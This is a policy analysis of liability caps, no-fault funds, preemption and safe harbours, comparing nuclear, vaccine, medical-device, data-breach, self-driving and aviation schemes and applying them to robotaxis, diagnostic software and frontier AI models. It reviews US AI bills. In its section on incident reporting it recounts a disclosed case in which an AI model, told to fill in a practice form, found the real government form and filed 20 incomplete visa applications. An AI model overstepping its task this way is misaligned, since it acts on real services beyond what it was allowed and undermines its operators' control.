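GovAI would require companies to preserve specified data and to report near misses, as well as incidents during training and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would trigger an independent investigation. Because these rules do not depend on someone being hurt, they would cover failures that no lawsuit reaches. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, also recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Without such rules, a ban on suits would leave the public relying mostly on what developers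 choose to publish. GovAI also proposes testing safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly, since a frank account of a failure could become evidence against the company that wrote it.

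## Which caps and safe harbours keep oversight, and which trade it away?

Some laws that limit lawsuits replace part of the money and evidence that victims and the public would otherwise lose. Six designs for limiting or rearranging liability already exist in other fields, and they differ mainly in who pays the victims and who still oversees the maker.

### The nuclear cap and the pool behind it

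In the 1950s insurers would not cover the worst accident a nuclear plant might have, and power companies would not build plants without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed this by capping damages. Each American plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every company that runs reactors owes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. That makes about $16 billion in all, and the industry owes nothing beyond it. Congress has promised to consider further help for victims but has not committed any money.

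The arrangement has worked well for a smaller accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers opened an office nearby and paid evacuated families' living expenses within days. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

In a $100 billion accident, though, victims would receive 16 cents on the dollar, and a company with a single reactor would owe the pool less than 0.2% of the harm. A payment that small can't keep the company careful. But the company would also lose a plant worth billions, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses every reactor, stations inspectors permanently at each site. The pool also gives companies a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, they founded an institute that inspects and grades their plants, and the grades affect what they pay for insurance.

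Congress originally limited the Act's protection to ten years but has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, and it now runs to 2065. An expiry date is a weak safeguard if lawmakers keep extending it without asking for new evidence.

### A levy on every vaccine dose

Between 1978 and 1981, families filed nine suits against makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, and two of the three American makers had left the market. The third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its yearly sales of the vaccine. In 1986 it charged $11.40 a dose and set aside about $8 of that for lawsuits. Later research mostly did not support the main allegation, that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage.

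Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault fund. A family claims against the government instead of the maker and need not prove that anyone was careless. If the child developed an officially listed injury within a set time after the dose, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. The fund also pays the family's lawyer, even when a reasonable claim fails. It covers medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, a limit that inflation has since cut to about a third of its original value. A tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents pays for the programme, so a dose of measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25. The tax can be this low because the fund compensates only about one person for every million doses.

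A family that rejects the fund's decision can still sue the maker, but not over the vaccine's design. The Supreme Court settled that in 2011 in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*. Two justices dissented, partly because they thought no one could then make manufacturers adopt safer designs.

Surveillance fills some of the gap. The 1986 Act requires doctors to report certain problems after vaccination, and two federal health agencies run a database that accepts reports from anyone. In July 1999, after 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants, the government advised doctors to stop using a rotavirus vaccine that it had licensed less than a year before. The maker withdrew it that October. Neither step required a lawsuit. The reports are unverified and incomplete, but the agencies can check a suspicion against the medical records of millions of patients.

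### When a regulator's approval ends the suit

Preemption blocks lawsuits without providing a fund to compensate injured people. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst when a doctor inflated it past the pressure on its label. The Supreme Court ruled that the patient's family could not sue over the design because the device had passed the FDA's strictest review. People in that position have only their own health insurance.

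The FDA reviews these devices closely before sale, spending about 1,200 hours on each application by its own estimate, compared with 20 for an ordinary one. But a maker can get later versions approved with much less evidence. Medtronic sold one such version, a heart defibrillator wire called Sprint Fidelis, until 2007, when it withdrew the wires because they could fracture. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 of them. A federal judge dismissed the patients' suits because of *Riegel*, but Medtronic agreed to pay $268 million in 2010 while their appeal was undecided, so preemption weakened their claims but left them with some settlement value.

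A company can also keep this protection after deceiving its regulator. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that injured patients cannot sue a company for deceiving the FDA, since punishing that is the agency's job. But small-aircraft makers lose their protection under the 1994 Act if they withhold the relevant information from their regulator. Preemption in this form gives up the most oversight of the six designs.

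### Ohio's defence for companies with good security

Whether a safe harbour keeps oversight depends on what condition a company must meet and who checks that it did. Since 2018, Ohio businesses sued over stolen customer data have had a complete defence to negligence claims if their security programme followed a recognised standard, such as the federal government's cybersecurity framework.

Under the Ohio rule, the company has to prove in court, after the theft, that it followed the standard, and its opponent can demand its records. A firm that adopted the standard on paper but ignored it in practice would risk being found out. The rule therefore denies some victims compensation but leaves discovery largely intact. Utah copied the idea in 2021 and added that a company loses the defence if it knew of a threat and failed to act in reasonable time.

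If the law instead granted immunity to any company that had filed the required document, a judge could dismiss the case before the company handed over any evidence.

### British insurers pay first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 changes who first pays crash victims without changing how much they can recover. If an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone injured, including whoever was in the driving seat. Victims don't have to prove a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from the maker or anyone else at fault.

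A family that sues once has little use for general knowledge about a car's software. An insurer that pays for hundreds of crashes can compare them, afford an engineer and refuse to cover a model that keeps failing. The rule does discourage adoption, because the car's insurer pays for any crash the car causes, while a human driver's insurer pays only if the driver was careless. As in Talley's model of mixed traffic, this puts a machine only slightly safer than people at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage is minor for one several times safer.

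The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a regulator. A self-driving car must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and a named company is responsible for how it drives. Withholding safety information is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies. State inspectors will investigate the causes of crashes without assigning blame. The government has aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

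### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots distrusted it because the FAA also punished them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the scheme in 1976. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, although the FAA still records the violation. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and it does not apply to pilots with another violation in the previous five years. NASA removes names before analysts study the reports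 and warn the industry. The scheme does not limit the legal rights of people injured in a crash.

| Design | Working model | Who pays victims | Who watches the maker | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages cap | Nuclear power | Industry pool, up to about $16 billion | Regulator, insurers, other operators | Payment above the cap |
| No-fault fund | Childhood vaccines | Fund, from a tax on doses | Health agencies | Suits over design, and their discovery |
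| Preemption | High-risk medical devices | Usually nobody | FDA | Suits over approved features, and their discovery |
| Compliance safe harbour | Data theft in Ohio | The company, unless it proves compliance | Courts, after the event | Payment from compliant companies |
| Insurer pays first | Self-driving cars in Britain | The car's insurer | Insurers and a regulator | Very little |
| Immunity for reporting | American aviation | Whoever already owed them | NASA and the FAA | Some penalties |

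### What American lawmakers have proposed for AI

American injury law is mostly state law, so a federal statute that overrides state AI rules might end injury lawsuits or leave them untouched, depending on its wording. In *Riegel* the Supreme Court treated the duties that juries enforce as state "requirements", so the federal law that overrode state requirements also overrode those duties.

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for broad preemption of state AI laws and opposed creating a new regulator (Mollenkamp, *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws*). Its proposal also warned against "open-ended liability, that could give rise to excessive litigation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By October, officials were relying on liability more than the proposal suggested. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury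 Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability law would be more effective than new rules.

Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for that job. There are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm or how careful its developer had to be, and the customer's instructions also shape what the agent does. The two White House positions are compatible only if preemption leaves ordinary injury suits in place, because otherwise the administration would be relying on lawsuits it had asked Congress to abolish.

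Senate negotiators are working on a version that would replace state AI laws with federal duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes terms that Reuters obtained from aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in court. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, are negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz has stressed biological and nuclear threats, and Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to test their models. The negotiators had published no text when Stan wrote in September.

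It is unclear whether the draft would let an injured person sue a developer for breaching the duty of care. If only the government can enforce the duty, the draft resembles the device rule, except that the government may not have examined every model. If victims can sue too, they would lose much less from the override of state law.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill in June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. General negligence law doesn't target AI, so most suits could probably still go ahead, but a developer could argue that a verdict about how it trained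 a model is a state rule on development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In October, Trahan proposed a second draft bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for catastrophic risks the same day. Together, Trahan's two drafts would take away some of the states' power to write rules for developers and give injured people a clearer claim against them.

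Two narrower bills would shield developers from liability. One is the RISE Act, which Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025. It would protect a developer from suits over mistakes its AI makes while a doctor, lawyer or other professional is using it, if the developer publishes the model's specifications and known limits. Lummis argues that professionals can then judge when to trust the tool, and that developers need predictable rules. The shield would not cover recklessness, and a developer would lose this protection by not updating the documents within 30 days of discovering a new kind of failure. Professionals would remain liable, which is the reverse of what the American Medical Association wants.

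Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would exempt AI developers from liability for disasters in which their models contribute to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have acted recklessly or on purpose, and must have published safety and transparency reports. The bill would not require anyone to check that the reports were true. If each death led to $5 million in damages, a careless developer that had published its reports would owe $495 million for 99 deaths and nothing for 100. OpenAI supported the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while avoiding a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed it because it would remove accountability.

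Other bills would expand liability. Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, soon after a Senate hearing where parents blamed chatbots for their teenagers' suicides. It would treat AI systems as products, let injured people sue in federal court over defective designs, and restrict contract terms that excuse developers from liability. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have also introduced a bill making developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, which would address a gap in computer crime law when an agent acts on its own. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with the White House and much of the Republican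 party.

| Proposal | Could victims still sue the developer? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Not over professional use, if the developer meets the conditions | Senate bill, June 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Not over the largest disasters, unless reckless or deliberate | State bill, apparently not enacted |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Unclear | No text as of September 2026 |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Probably, under general state law | House draft, June 2026 |
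| AI LEAD Act | Yes, more easily | Senate bill, September 2025 |
| CLAIM Act | Yes, more easily | House draft, October 2026 |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Yes, more easily, over hacking | Senate bill, autumn 2026 |

Federal bills that have not passed will lapse when a new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they plan to require independent testing of advanced systems and may clarify when companies are responsible for harm. Liability shields for developers therefore look less likely in 2027 than they did in spring 2026, though any new liability law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

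### Relief for companies that report incidents

The government's latest idea, which concerns regulators' penalties more than lawsuits, followed an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

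The White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. Days later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that covers any significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that breaks through its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses, and the agencies ask developers to preserve evidence and keep logs that nobody can alter undetected. If companies followed the guidance, the government would learn of failures that could never lead to a lawsuit because they injured no one.

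Companies may still hold back because, as Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor can also use a candid report. The task force discussed this problem at a private meeting on 12 November, and accounts differ on whom it wants to protect.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) uses a statement from an administration spokesperson to describe options for encouraging critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. According to that summary, the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. An article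 on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), cites an unnamed official and presents the relief as an incentive for AI developers.

The spokesperson's statement is the firmest of these, so the relief is probably meant mainly for companies that AI agents attack. That matters because a bank that reports a break-in helps expose someone else's failure, whereas a developer that reports its own agent's break-in would receive leniency for harm it may have caused. All three accounts describe relief from regulators, with no mention of ending victims' lawsuits.

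The plan also lacks an equivalent of NASA. Pilots would not confide in the agency that punished them, and AI companies may feel the same about a task force that had warned them of consequences a month earlier. The public, by contrast, worries that officials will be too close to the companies or to the president. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence.

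### Five questions for any shield

These cases suggest five questions to ask before limiting liability for an AI system.

1. Is the system safer than the people it would replace, according to data that its maker did not control?
2. Does its maker pay a larger share of the harm than those people do, by more than enough to cancel the gain in safety?
3. Without lawsuits, would another body still see the system's failures?
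4. Does the protection lapse if the maker conceals a failure?
5. Does the protection expire unless lawmakers renew it on fresh evidence?

If the system is no safer than people, slower adoption doesn't reduce safety. If its maker doesn't pay a disproportionate share, liability isn't what is slowing adoption, and a shield would reduce victims' compensation without speeding adoption. Where a shield does seem useful, policymakers can use the questions about failures, concealment and expiry to choose its design. The nuclear cap does well on outside supervision but badly on expiry, because Congress has extended it so far ahead. Preemption for medical devices has no expiry date, and a maker can keep it even after misleading the regulator.

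### A robotaxi fleet

Waymo's cars meet the safety test for injuries in the cities where they operate, but not yet for deaths. The company also does not seem to need help paying for harm, since liability would block its cars only if it paid about five times as large a share of the harm from injuries as a human driver does.

A liability cap for robotaxis would therefore give up compensation, and evidence like the Key Largo data file, to solve a problem that the leading fleet doesn't have. Britain's insurer-first rule suits robotaxis better because it would spare victims an expensive product suit and give insurers a reason to demand the cars' data.

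One objection to this verdict is that it judges the whole industry by a company with a very rich owner. Liability may weigh more heavily on smaller firms and on private buyers of driverless cars. If the cars are safer, delay means more deaths. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, with roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If liability delayed the automation of 1% of that driving by a year, and driverless cars would have halved the death rate, about 190 more people would die.

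But a cap saves those people only if liability caused the delay, and there are ways to remove the disadvantage at less cost to victims. In the earlier example, paying in full for deaths added $480 a year to the cost of a private driverless car. The government could pay buyers that amount for a few years while the evidence on deaths accumulates. Taxpayers, rather than the families of people the cars kill, would then pay for faster adoption.

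### A diagnostic tool that works alone

The safety evidence for diagnosis is weaker, since the large Swedish screening trial tested software only together with radiologists. A diagnostic tool should get no liability protection until an independent trial shows that it does at least as well on its own as doctors do.

Unlike robotaxis, safer cancer-detection software could increase the total liability bill. In the earlier example, software that halved the number of missed cancers still raised the expected number of claims from one to 1.5. Even in this unfavourable case, a modest limit that reduced the cost of each claim against the software by a third would make the bills with and without the software equal.

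A fund like the one for vaccines would be too expensive if it paid for every missed cancer. If software misses five cancers in every 10,000 scans and the fund pays $250,000 for each, the levy would have to be $125 a scan, about three times what the radiologist in the earlier example costs. A small levy can cover vaccine injuries because they are rare, but missed diagnoses are too common for that. To keep the levy small, the fund would have to pay only for misses that a panel of doctors judged obvious.

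A limit on pain-and-suffering damages would be simpler. The limit should apply only to tools that have passed an independent trial, last perhaps five years, and end at once if the maker hides errors. Doctors should keep reading a random sample of the scans and send the results to the FDA, because patients whose cancer the software missed may never find out why it was caught late. The maker should remain liable for everything else, as Digital Diagnostics already agrees to be for its eye-disease software.

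This verdict rests on a comparison with a good radiologist, but many patients don't have one. If a clinic's patients wait four months for a specialist or never see one, software a little worse than the specialist could still save lives, and requiring a trial against specialists would keep it from the people who need it most. For those clinics, the trial should instead compare the software with the care that patients actually receive. The shield should apply only where that comparison holds, because otherwise the company would win approval in places with no doctors and then sell the tool to hospitals that have them.

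### A frontier model

The question of whether an AI system is safer than humans doesn't apply to the most capable general-purpose models. A model that writes software for one customer and answers medical questions for another replaces no single group of people, so there is no human benchmark for it. Its developer probably already pays too little in damages, because suits over AI incidents face obstacles.

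Other bodies learn little about what goes wrong. Fischer and Presta found in late November that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report. GovAI notes that even the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent outside investigation. The White House's agreement with the leading developers supports external audits, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire safety auditors by the end of the month. The agreement is not binding, so companies would face no legal penalty for missing the deadline.

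A cap, preemption of injury suits or a shield like the one in the Illinois bill would therefore be hard to justify. Limited immunity for reporting is easier to justify, because it could reveal failures that no lawsuit would. It should work as it does for pilots, with the company reporting within days to a body that cannot punish it. Regulators would waive some penalties, but not those for deliberate or concealed conduct. Anyone injured could still sue and demand the underlying logs. The immunity should end after a year or two unless the reports have proved useful.

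The hardest objection to uncapped liability is that it does little for the victims of a catastrophe. If an accident does $100 billion of harm and the developer can pay only $20 billion before it goes bankrupt, the victims get a fifth of what they are owed. If ten developers instead shared liability through a pool, as nuclear companies do, and each had to pay up to $5 billion, the victims would get $50 billion, possibly without years of litigation.

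That is a good argument for a pool, but a pool does not require a cap. If the developer at fault paid its full $20 billion and the other nine paid $5 billion each, victims would receive $65 billion, and the developer at fault would have four times as much to lose as under the cap. The other companies would also have a reason to inspect one another's safety work. Developers would probably refuse to join voluntarily, because the nuclear industry accepted its pool in exchange for a cap, so Congress would have to impose the pool or offer something else in return. A cap would be easier to defend if a regulator first had the power to inspect AI developers as closely as nuclear regulators inspect reactors.
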